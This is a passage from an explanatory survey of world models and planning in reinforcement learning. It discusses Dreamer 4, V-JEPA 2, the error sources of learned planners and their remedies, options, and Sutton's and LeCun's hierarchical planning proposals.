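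Training has three phases. First, a transformer learns to predict the video, in compressed form, from earlier frames and actions. Next, the researchers add a reward predictor and a policy that learns to imitate the players on a given task. Finally, the policy practises inside the world model by reinforcement learning, starting from moments in the recordings. A penalty keeps the policy close to the imitation policy, much as AlphaZero's search stays close to its network's move probabilities. The video prediction can depend on the agent's actions but not on its task, so the model can't predict success merely because the task calls for it.

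Hafner and colleagues ran the finished agent in 1,000 new worlds for 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of runs and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation policy built on Gemma 3, a Google model pretrained on text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Compared with imitation alone, practice inside the world model helped most at the hardest stages and made the agent faster.

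The main point of comparison is VPT, an earlier Minecraft agent from OpenAI that learned by imitating YouTube videos. One version then practised in the real game.

| Agent | Recorded human play (hours) | Own play in the game (hours) | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | About 272,500 | None | Mouse and keyboard | None |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | About 272,500 | 194,000 | Mouse and keyboard | Yes |
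| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 | Simplified crafting | Found by every agent trained |
| Dreamer 4 | About 2,500 | None | Mouse and keyboard | In 0.7% of runs |

The last two results measure different things. DreamerV3's agents each found a diamond at some point in training, while Dreamer 4's percentage is a success rate after training. The researchers also helped Dreamer 4 with planning by giving it a fixed list of tasks to do in order, such as collecting wood before making tools. It had to learn how to do each task, but not which one should come next.

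Most of Dreamer 4's knowledge of Minecraft came from video alone. Hafner and colleagues trained other versions of the model on all the video but only some of the players' actions. With 100 hours of actions, the model's predictions got at least 85% of the benefit of having all 2,541 hours, by two measures of image similarity. In another test, the model was given actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, and its predictions still got about 76% to 80% of the benefit in two other regions that look very different. This matters for robotics because the internet has a huge amount of video, but almost none of it comes with a record of actions.

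### V-JEPA 2

Meta's V-JEPA 2 also learns mainly from video, but it never reconstructs an image. It uses the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA encodes part of its input and predicts the encoding of the rest, so it can represent the path of a moving ball without predicting the position of every leaf on the trees behind it.

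*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides parts of a video and predicts their latent representation. A second encoder, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's, produces the training target. The system doesn't have to reconstruct an image, so without this arrangement it could give everything the same representation. Training used over a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's actions.

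To plan, a system has to predict the effects of its own actions. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The recordings included failed attempts and had no rewards or task descriptions. The network predicts the next latent state from the current one, the position of the robot's hand, and an action (a change in the hand's position, angle or grip).

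A person then shows the robot a photograph of the goal, such as a cup in its gripper. The planner looks for actions whose predicted outcome has a latent state close to that of the photograph:

1. It samples 800 random actions (or short sequences of actions) and predicts the outcome of each.
2. It keeps the ones that come closest to the goal and samples new actions around them.
3. After 10 rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture, and plans again.

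Replanning compensates for some of the model's errors. In one test, the correct action was to move the hand 10 centimetres, but the model rated a move of about 5 centimetres as best. The direction was right, so the system could still reach the goal by replanning from the hand's new position.

Assran and colleagues tried the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations. These are average success rates over ten trials of each task in each laboratory:

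| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The success rates are rough because there were few trials. The robot picked up and placed the box more often than it passed the separate grasping test, even though placing the box requires grasping it. For the pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the system switched between goals on a fixed schedule. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

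Predicting latent states made the search much faster. Assran and colleagues ran the same planner with Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia. Choosing each action took four minutes with Cosmos, even with a tenth as many samples, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC. In one laboratory, the planner using Cosmos reached target positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. The model's predictions seem to have been too inaccurate for handling objects, though its slowness also limited how many candidate actions the planner could try.

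### Interactive video models

Some video models generate each frame in response to a user's actions, so the user can move around the scene as in a video game. The best known are Google DeepMind's Genie models. Dreamer 4's world model also works this way and runs at 21 frames a second on one graphics processor.

A learned model can produce realistic pictures and still get the consequences of actions wrong. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap asked a person to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside several models of Minecraft. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis would fill in large structures that the player had never built. A plan made with Oasis could therefore include only a few blocks for a whole house. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds,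 and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

Genie 3 covers a much wider variety of scenes than these models, but as of September 2025 its only inputs were camera movements and a single "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues couldn't give it the same test. They judged that models of its kind still handled precise physical interactions poorly, which limits their use for training agents.

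In their survey *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) credit Genie with generating interactive environments and V-JEPA 2 with robotic planning. The remaining problems they list include compounding error, where small prediction errors grow over a long rollout, the difficulty of transferring skills from simulation to reality, and the lack of shared tests. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory warns that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it doesn't accurately track hidden parts of the scene or the effects of actions. The team also disputes LeCun's view that reconstructing images is the wrong objective. It agrees that perfect pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but argues that reconstruction is a good way to find out what information a latent state has lost, and that only testing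 can settle how much that loss matters.

### Planning in advance or on the spot

| Design | What the model predicts | When it plans | What the main tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Next state and reward | In the background | Finding routes in small mazes |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy | Before each move, with the results also used for training | Three board games and 57 Atari games |
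| DreamerV3 | Latent state, image and reward | In the background | Over 150 games and simulated control tasks |
| Dreamer 4 | Compressed video and reward | In the background | Minecraft |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Latent state | Before each action | Moving a cup or a box with one type of robot arm |

Planning in the background makes decisions fast. Dreamer 4 has to choose 20 actions a second, which would be impossible at V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action. At that speed, the 18 actions of a pick-and-place task take nearly five minutes of planning. But V-JEPA 2-AC can work towards a new goal as soon as someone shows it a photograph of it, while DreamerV3 has to retrain its policy when the reward changes.

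The range of tasks is narrower than it may appear from the table. MuZero and DreamerV3 each used one learning algorithm throughout but trained separately for each game or task, so a network that had mastered chess couldn't play Go. V-JEPA 2's encoder is more general because it learned from all kinds of video, but its planner has handled only simple movements within reach of a single arm. The Shanghai team assumes that the diversity of a system's training data limits how widely it can generalise, and that a better design only helps it approach that limit faster. None of these experiments tests that assumption directly.

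The two ways of planning can also work together, as they do in AlphaZero. Assran and colleagues suggest training a policy inside V-JEPA 2-AC's imagined world and using that policy to give the search a better starting point. Zidan and colleagues describe a similar idea in FutureX, a self-driving system that normally drives without looking ahead and runs its latent world model only when traffic is complicated enough to need it.

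## Why does planning with learned models often fail?

Many researchers describe planning with learned models as poorly solved, even though all the systems in the previous section did it. This claim has several versions, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

### What the critics assert

Richard Sutton, who designed Dyna, and two colleagues in Alberta describe the problem most directly in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), a research programme for the following 5 to 10 years. They write that some forms of planning are well understood, but that how to plan "effectively and generally" remains unclear. They find it difficult to handle approximation (a learned function instead of an exact table), temporal abstraction (actions that last many steps) and chance. They still consider planning necessary, and according to the plan's abstract, agents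 must plan with a learned model to adapt rapidly. But they don't single out planning as the biggest gap, since they think perception may be the least understood part of their agent.

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) argue that reinforcement learning needs planning with a model that is abstract in both state and time. They write that deep learning has made progress on state abstraction, but that researchers have rarely used abstraction in time.

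Sutton has since placed more of the blame on learning. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk for the NeurIPS conference, he calls for "world models and planning" but makes planning the last of five steps. The agent must first construct features, set itself subtasks based on them, learn how to solve each subtask, and learn a model of what each solution does. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he named two unsolved problems, continual learning (learning new things without losing old ones) and generating new features from existing ones. He said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples of his design.

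Yann LeCun objects to models that reconstruct images, not to planning with a learned model. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, his research programme puts predictive world models at the centre of reasoning and action.

The surveys make narrower claims. Both the survey by Zidan and colleagues and the Shanghai roadmap list compounding error as an open problem. The roadmap also raises the concern that training data is incomplete, because physical systems keep changing and the most important events, such as rare and dangerous faults, may never appear in a fixed set of recordings.

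These researchers all claim that planning with learned models is not yet reliable in general. Three faults cause much of this unreliability.

### Errors that grow with each step

Suppose a model predicts one step ahead with an error of at most e when it starts from a correct description of the situation. In a rollout, only the first prediction starts from a correct description, and every later one starts from the model's own slightly wrong output.

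The damage depends on how sensitive the model is to its starting point. If two starting states differ by some amount, suppose that the predicted next states differ by at most L times that amount. Then the error after k + 1 steps has two parts, the old error multiplied by L and the new error from the latest prediction:

error after k + 1 steps ≤ L × (error after k steps) + e

The limit is e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up the series for H steps gives

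error after H steps ≤ e × (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to at most e × H. With e = 0.01, the limits are:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 11.8 |

With L at 0.9, the limit stays just below 0.1 however long the rollout gets. A marble in a bowl behaves like this. It ends up near the bottom wherever it starts, so early mistakes about its position stop mattering. Billiard balls behave in the opposite way because each collision magnifies a small error in the angle. When L is above 1, greater accuracy helps little. At L = 1.2, halving e allows only about four more steps before the limit returns to its previous value.

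*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) proves a version of this bound for models of networks, such as a group of AI agents connected to tools. It also derives a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses by planning with the learned model instead of the true one. The part of the regret bound due to rollout error grows faster than linearly with the number of steps if the discount times the growth factor is above 1. With a discount of 0.9 and a growth factor of 1.2, the product is 1.08, so discounting distant rewards isn't enough to contain the error.

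These formulas describe the worst case, and real errors often partly cancel or fade. In Song and Cai's experiments, the estimated growth factor was about 225 per step for networks in which every node connects to every other, yet these networks had the smallest typical error after 32 steps among the seven types tested. Rollouts diverged most often on networks where a few nodes have most of the connections, although the estimated factor there was only about 24. A rollout with a large bound may therefore still be accurate, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

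### Search that finds the model's mistakes

A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan's predicted value can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates its value, and the planner cannot directly tell which. The tendency to select overestimated plans is called model exploitation.

A planner that picks the best-looking plan can overestimate its value even if the model's errors are random. Suppose that every plan is truly worth 0, and that the model's estimate of each plan has an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A plan picked at random will appear to be worth 0 on average. The best-looking of 100 plans will appear to be worth about 2.5, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 3.9, even though both are worth 0.

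Now suppose one of the plans is truly worth 2. It gets the highest estimate about 32% of the time among 100 candidates, but only about 4% of the time among 10,000. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search includes thousands more worthless plans, any of which the model could overestimate enough to rank first.

In practice, the effect is usually weaker than this, because a wider search often also finds better plans and similar plans tend to share the same errors. But many planners do more than sample plans once. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner, for example, refines its best candidates over several rounds. This kind of refinement can lead towards an error in the model as easily as towards a good plan.

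### Better predictions and worse plans

Developers usually train a model to predict as accurately as possible on average. A planner only needs the model to rank the available actions correctly. The gap between these two aims is called objective mismatch.

Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and action B is worth 0.9. A model that estimates A at 0.94 and B at 0.96 is off by only 0.06 on each, but it leads the planner to choose B. Another model that estimates them at 1.5 and 1.4 is off by 0.5 on each, and the planner correctly chooses A.

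*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that predict latent states and found that the less accurate one was better for planning. The existing model, LeWM, uses a general neural network trained to predict one step at a time. The paper's own model, SALT, uses a much simpler rule: for a given action, it multiplies the latent state by a fixed set of numbers and adds a fixed amount. An error in the state therefore grows or shrinks in the same way wherever it occurs. SALT was also trained on five-step rollouts, in which the model continues from its own predictions.

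SALT's one-step prediction error was between 1.48 and 2.19 times as large as LeWM's. With the same planner, it nevertheless had a higher success rate on all four tasks:

| Task | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (moving between two rooms) | 90.7% | 98.0% |
| Reacher (reaching with a two-jointed arm) | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| PushT (pushing a block into position) | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| OGBench-Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 67.3% | 94.0% |
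| Average | 82.7% | 92.7% |

The difference on PushT is too small to mean much, and Zhang and colleagues trained only one model of each kind per task. Each model also learns its own latent space, so the prediction errors aren't in exactly the same units. But the large gain on OGBench-Cube is hard to dismiss. In a separate set of 150 matched trials on that task, SALT succeeded 43 times where LeWM failed, and the reverse never happened.

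Compounding error explains part of the difference in success between LeWM and SALT. Over 20 steps on PushT, LeWM's rollout error grew by a factor of about 12.8 and SALT's by about 6.3. But on OGBench-Cube, where the difference in success was largest, the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the range tested.

Zhang and colleagues also examined how plans failed on OGBench-Cube. They compared the predicted cost of the planner's best candidates just before the robot acted with the predicted cost when the planner started again from the result. In 35 of LeWM's 52 failures, the cost rose to more than five times its earlier value. Some increase is normal, because the second figure comes from an earlier stage of the planner's refinement, but SALT had only 3 failures of this kind. Model exploitation would produce plans that look good until the robot tries them, although an unlucky prediction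 error could too.

### Where planning helps MuZero

MuZero's designers partly addressed objective mismatch by training its model to predict rewards, values and policies instead of images. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured what planning contributes to MuZero on eight tasks. They switched on and off its three uses of search: computing training targets, choosing the actions it learns from, and choosing actions in the final test. On their scale, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is that of the full program.

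| Use of the search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, with training targets from one step of look-ahead | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses during training | 90.3% |
| Both uses during training, and choosing actions in the test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of planning came during training. Search in the final test made a large difference in only two of the eight tasks, Go on a small board and Acrobot, in which the program must swing up a two-part pendulum. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained programs run 625 simulations per move, many more than most had used in training, the median score fell 4.7 points below its normal level. They suggest compounding error as a possible reason.

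Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator should remove that problem, but it raised the median by only about 2 points, even with more search. Some of the programs may have had little left to gain. Hamrick and colleagues also found that errors in the value function can ruin a search. When they used breadth-first search, which examines all possible moves evenly instead of following the policy's suggestions, scores collapsed even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five possible actions at each step, looking one step ahead at all five and choosing the one with the best value was much worse than following the policy. The value function was probably least accurate for moves that the policy rarely makes, so a search that covered all moves evenly was likely to find one whose value was far too high and exploit that error, which was in the value function rather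 than the model.

The experiments also tested whether planning helps an agent cope with new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then gave it new ones. With the learned model, planning improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Planning with the perfect simulator helped more, but scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. MuZero can search only a small part of a maze, whereas the planner in the four-room example could search every room. It therefore depends on its policy and value function to guide the search, and those were trained on other mazes.

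The study is limited because each program learned a single task and most of the tasks involved little chance or hidden information. It also measured scores after a fixed, large amount of training, so the results provide little evidence about whether planning helps an agent learn from less data. Hamrick and colleagues point out that many popular test environments may not require much planning.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

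*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) compared the rewards that MuZero's learned model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences actually brought. The study trained dozens of MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout.

The model's predictions for the agent's usual behaviour were very accurate one or a few steps ahead, but the errors grew with the length of the rollout, even within the 5 or 10 steps over which the researchers had trained the model. When He and colleagues ranked action sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, they found that the model was less accurate for the unlikely ones, because it had learned from the agent's own behaviour, which included few such sequences.

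This is a problem because planning is meant to find something better than the agent's usual behaviour. He and colleagues tested this by taking the model from one stage of training and using it to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made large errors in evaluating the later, better policies. If a model greatly underestimates a good policy, searching deeper with that model won't reveal that the policy is good.

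The researchers then let the agents plan with and without guidance from the policy. To isolate the model's contribution, they replaced the value function in the search with rollouts in the model. Without guidance, planning worked to some extent in the cart task but failed completely in the other two. With guidance, it improved on the policy in the cart and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than planning with a perfect model did. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy alone.

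In both AlphaZero and MuZero, the policy saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero, it also keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In the cart task, He and colleagues confirmed that searches guided by the policy had smaller prediction errors than searches without it. But this guidance also limits how far planning can improve on what the agent already does.

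The three tasks are simple, with no randomness or hidden information, and the findings apply only to MuZero's way of training a model. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reconstruct images might generalise better when data is scarce, because it gets more information from each example.

### More planning on PushT

*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) shows in a small experiment how extra planning can turn a success into a failure. The experiment used PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a block into position. The planner starts with a sequence of actions and repeatedly adjusts it to bring the predicted outcome closer to a picture of the goal. It then carries out five commands and plans again.

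Chen ran eight scenes with each of two related versions of LeWM, for 16 cases in total. In every case, the first ten commands were the same. The next planning session then used 4, 8 or 12 adjustments, and all later sessions used 8. The number of successful cases fell from 9 with 4 adjustments to 8 with 8 adjustments and 7 with 12. No case that failed with fewer adjustments succeeded with more, so even choosing the best number for each case afterwards would have given only 9 successes.

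In the cases where the outcome changed, additional planning lowered the predicted cost but caused the task to fail. With one version of the model, 4 adjustments produced a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7, and the task succeeded. With 8 or 12 adjustments, the predicted cost fell to 10.3, but the task failed. With the other version, a plan with a predicted cost of 21.7 succeeded and one with a predicted cost of 7.5 failed.

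This looks like model exploitation, but the experiment can't establish the cause. Chen lists several possible causes besides an inaccurate model. For example, distance in the latent space may be a poor measure of progress, or the later planning sessions may have worked badly in the new situation. Every change in outcome came from a single scene, so the study shows that extra planning can do harm but provides almost no evidence of how often it does.

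Chen also compared four planners in a separate test on 16 other scenes, all using the same learned model. Chen's own planner solved 8, and two conventional methods solved 7 and 2. LePlanner, a much larger neural network that other researchers had trained to produce plans, solved all 16. It needed less than 6 seconds of computing time for the whole test, while Chen's planner needed 59. Some of those scenes may have been in the model's training data, and LePlanner differs from the other planners in several ways. But the learned model was clearly good enough for a planner to succeed, so the other planners' failures can't all be due to the model.

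### Remedies

Researchers have a remedy for each fault, and each remedy has a cost:

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Short rollouts | Compounding error | The value function must estimate everything that comes later |
| Replanning | Compounding error | It takes computation and can't undo a harmful action |
| Multi-step training | Compounding error and objective mismatch | It makes some models worse |
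| Training on rewards and values | Objective mismatch | The model becomes specific to one task |
| Ensembles | Model exploitation | Models trained on the same data can share mistakes |
| Penalties for uncertainty | Model exploitation | The planner may reject good but unfamiliar plans |

Short rollouts are often enough. MuZero still performed reasonably well in Sokoban and Go when Hamrick and colleagues limited its search during training to two steps ahead. DreamerV3 also keeps its imagined rollouts short. A related idea, which He and colleagues mention, is to run a model backwards from a real situation to the situations that might have led to it. If the model is wrong, the planner updates the value of an imaginary situation, which does less harm than giving a real one a false value.

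Replanning starts from a new observation instead of the model's prediction, so prediction errors don't accumulate from one plan to the next. V-JEPA 2-AC handled its model's errors this way. But replanning doesn't correct a model that ranks plans wrongly, because the next plan comes from the same model. In Chen's failed cases, the planner could replan seven more times after the session with extra adjustments but never recovered.

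Multi-step training gives the model practice at continuing from its own predictions. Zhang and colleagues tested it separately from the design of the model:

| Training | LeWM | SALT |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 82.7% | 84.4% |
| Five-step rollouts | 77.8% | 92.7% |

The longer training raised SALT's average success rate by 8.3 points and lowered LeWM's by 4.9. SALT's simpler design had only a small advantage without the longer training, so most of the improvement came from combining the two. Song and Cai also trained their network models on longer rollouts, and added a penalty on large weights to keep L small. Their model stayed stable over long rollouts where a standard one diverged, and its one-step predictions were no less accurate.

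An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Averaging five models with independent errors would reduce the standard deviation in the earlier example from 1 to about 0.45. The best-looking of 100 worthless plans would then appear worth 1.1 instead of 2.5. In reality the reduction is smaller, because models that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes.

Disagreement among the models is also a useful sign that an estimate may be unreliable. Suppose three models estimate one plan's value at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and another's at 0, 1 and 3.5. The second plan has the higher average, 1.5 compared with 1.0. If the planner subtracts the standard deviation of the estimates, however, the first plan scores about 0.92 and the second about 0.03. MuZero has no such penalty, but He and colleagues argue that its policy has a similar effect because it steers the search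 away from actions the model hasn't learned about.

Whether caution is desirable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A robot near people should avoid plans whose outcomes its model can't predict well. An agent that can safely experiment may learn more by trying such plans, and He and colleagues describe methods that steer an agent toward situations where its model's predictions are uncertain. If a promising plan then fails, the agent at least gets the data it needs to correct the model.

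### Where the claim is too strong

The evidence that planning with learned models is poorly solved is strongest for long rollouts, unfamiliar actions and tasks that involve moving several objects. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the cube task in which the robot had to position two cubes at once. LeWM succeeded in 36.0% of trials, barely above the 32.7% for random actions. SALT reached 54.0%, far below its 94.0% with one cube.

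Learned models can still be useful for planning. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, searching with a learned model during training nearly doubled the median score. MuZero also matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In both cases, the agent could collect a huge amount of experience of the same task it would later face.

Learning with a model can also take less data than learning without one. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization* (2022) reports this for environments with a factored structure, where each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one. Ten independent light switches have 1,024 possible combinations, but a model that learns how each switch works can predict all of them after seeing only a few. A model-free learner that treats each combination as a separate case would have to try far more. A model's errors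 also don't always hurt the plans made with it. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent with a learned model did better than one with a perfect model, because the learned model smoothed out the rewards and the effects of actions.

Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski's version of the claim is harder to dispute because they ask for planning that is both effective and general. LePlanner solved every scene in Chen's test, but it was trained for that task. MuZero's search works well near the behaviour it was trained on and poorly elsewhere. The remedies make planning more dependable mostly by keeping it short or close to familiar situations, so they don't show how an agent could plan far ahead in a new one.

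## Can a system learn to plan in larger steps?

A plan can reach far ahead in a few steps if each step spans a long time. People plan a trip as a taxi ride, a flight and a walk, and work out the individual movements only as they need them. A program that planned this way would make only a few predictions for a long task, which would avoid much of the trouble with long rollouts.

### Why small steps don't scale

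Suppose an agent can take 4 actions at each of 1,000 steps. There are 4^1000 possible sequences, a number with 603 digits. If the task is divided into ten stages of 100 steps, and the agent has 4 ways of carrying out each stage, there are only 4^10 sequences, or about a million, and a computer can check them all.

Planners rarely check every sequence of actions. AlphaZero's network lets it skip nearly all of them, and the planner in the four rooms stored just one value per room. But a network gives good guidance only in situations similar to those it was trained on, and no program can store a separate value for every possible state of a kitchen.

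Larger steps can also reduce compounding error. If a model's one-step predictions are off by at most 0.01 and the errors simply add up, the total error after 1,000 steps could be as much as 10. If another model covers the same 1,000 steps in ten stages and predicts the result of each stage with an error of at most 0.1, its total error would be at most 1.

The million sequences are useful only if at least one is a good plan. A designer or the agent has to find the right 4 ways of carrying out a stage, and the agent has to learn to perform them.

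### Options and option models

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of a larger step, the option, which Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999. An option is a learned course of action that a planner treats as a single choice. It has three parts:

- a set of states in which it may start
- a policy to follow while it runs
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability that it ends in each state it reaches.

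An option for "leave the room" could start anywhere in the room, follow a policy that heads for the door, and stop in the doorway. Some later versions remove the limit on where an option can start.

To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of it. An option model predicts two things for an option o that starts in state s. One is r(s, o), the total discounted reward that the agent can expect while the option runs. The other is p(s′ | s, o), the probability that the option stops in state s′, discounted by the time it takes to get there. The planner can then use almost the same rule as for single actions:

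V(s) ← the highest value, over all options o, of r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) V(s′)

Options last for different lengths of time, so each option's p already includes its discount and the rule needs no separate γ. A single action is an option that always stops after one step, and planners can freely mix single actions with longer options.

In the four rooms, entering room 4 gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The option "go right until room 3" takes two moves from room 1 and collects no reward, so r is 0 and p for room 3 is 0.9² = 0.81. Room 3 is worth 1, so room 1 is worth 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, the same as when the planner went one room at a time. In a row of 1,000 rooms, the value of the reward would take 999 sweeps to reach room 1 with single moves, but only 10 with an option that goes 100 rooms to the right or stops at the end of the row.

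### Finding useful options

The mathematics of options is well understood, but it doesn't determine which options a system should learn. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) showed that a badly chosen option can make planning slower. It used a grid of two rooms joined by a single opening, with the start in one room and a reward of 1 in the other. Each step in a field between the start and the opening gave a reward of -1.

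A common way to find options is to look for bottlenecks, such as the opening in this grid, and learn the shortest path to them. Here the shortest path crosses the penalized field. A planner given an accurate model of that option needed more computation to find the best route than it did with single moves alone, because it had to consider the option every time, though the option was rarely part of a good route. A second option, which took account of the penalty along the way, reached the opening by going round the field and made planning much faster.

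The second option came from what Sutton and his co-authors call a reward-respecting subtask. The agent tries to collect as much of the original reward as possible, and gets a bonus for stopping where a chosen feature of the state is strong. With a weight of 1 on the bonus, the agent avoided the field, but with a weight of 100, the bonus for reaching the opening was large enough that it went straight through. In a larger grid with some randomness, options of this kind were also more useful for planning than those from three other methods.

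Sutton and colleagues call this a partial solution to option discovery. Their method turns a feature into an option, but somebody still has to supply the feature. In the two-room example, the agent's state description had one entry per square, and the researchers picked the entry for the opening. A robot with a camera gets millions of pixel values, and no single value indicates a doorway.

### Sutton's OaK architecture

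OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is Sutton's proposal for an agent that does all of this by itself. The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of its options. MIT CSAIL, which hosted one of his lectures, gives the cycle as five steps, shown here with the example of a household robot:

1. Create a new feature, such as one that is strong when a cupboard is open.
2. Set a subtask of making that feature strong.
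3. Learn an option that solves the subtask, in this case opening the cupboard.
4. Learn a model of the option, which might predict that the cupboard will be open in six seconds with the robot's hand on the handle.
5. Plan with the model, for example by combining it with an option for picking up a plate.

The agent repeats the cycle, and new features can build on old ones. Every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs. Each learned weight has its own step size, which the agent adjusts according to how well learning is going.

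Sutton wants the design to contain nothing specific to any one world. According to the site galtay's summary of his talk, the agent should also grow from experience as it runs, without a special training phase, and only computing power should limit how sophisticated it becomes. His reason, The Tech reported, is that the world is too big for designers to work out the right abstractions in advance, so an agent has to "get more complex" at run time.

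Methods exist for the last four steps, at least in small problems. The grid experiments used standard learning rules to get from a subtask to an option, a model and a plan. At MIT, Sutton called the first step one of two unsolved problems. The other is continual learning, which affects every step because a neural network that keeps training tends to overwrite what it learned earlier and can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. An agent with hundreds of options would have to keep all of them working while it learned more.

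On a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the overwriting problem "totally curable" with ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used parts of a network so that it stays able to learn. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build AI agents. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton says that deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas" before it can support AI's more ambitious goals. OaK remains a research plan supported by small experiments, and neither Oak Lab nor anyone else has shown a large working example.

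### LeCun's 2022 design

Yann LeCun set out a rival plan in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. LeCun (2022) asks how machines could learn to represent both what they perceive and what they plan to do at several levels of abstraction. His design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the system's sensors.
- The world model predicts future states for a proposed sequence of actions.
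- The cost module computes what LeCun's lecture slides from April 2022 call "discomfort", a number that the system tries to keep low. One part of it is fixed by design, and the other learns to predict future discomfort.
- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states together with their costs.
- The actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The configurator sets up the other five modules for the task at hand.

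Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the design assumes every module is differentiable. The system can therefore calculate how a small change in a module's input would change the final cost. The actor can start with a rough sequence of actions, adjust each one in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, has to sample hundreds of candidate actions and see which ones turn out best.

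For long tasks, LeCun proposes a stack of predictors. The lowest predicts the near future in detail. The next takes the lowest predictor's latent states as input and predicts further ahead in less detail. In a car, the lower predictor might predict the positions of nearby vehicles over the next second, while the upper predictor predicts only that the car will reach the next junction in about a minute.

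Planning starts at the highest level, which searches for a short sequence of large steps that leads to the goal. The states it predicts become targets for the level below, which plans smaller steps to reach them. This repeats down to the lowest level, which produces motor commands.

OaK and LeCun's design both need abstractions of state as well as time, but they get them differently. An OaK agent learns from its own actions and rewards, and chooses features that it can turn into options. LeCun expects most of the learning to come from observation, with each level keeping whatever it can predict at its timescale. His plan also has a gap. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists learning to break a task into sub-goals among the open problems in LeCun's plan.

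### A manager and a worker

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) presented Director, a program in the Dreamer line that was an early success with learned hierarchies. Its two policies share one world model. Every 8 steps the "manager" picks a latent state as a goal, and the "worker" chooses individual actions to reach it.

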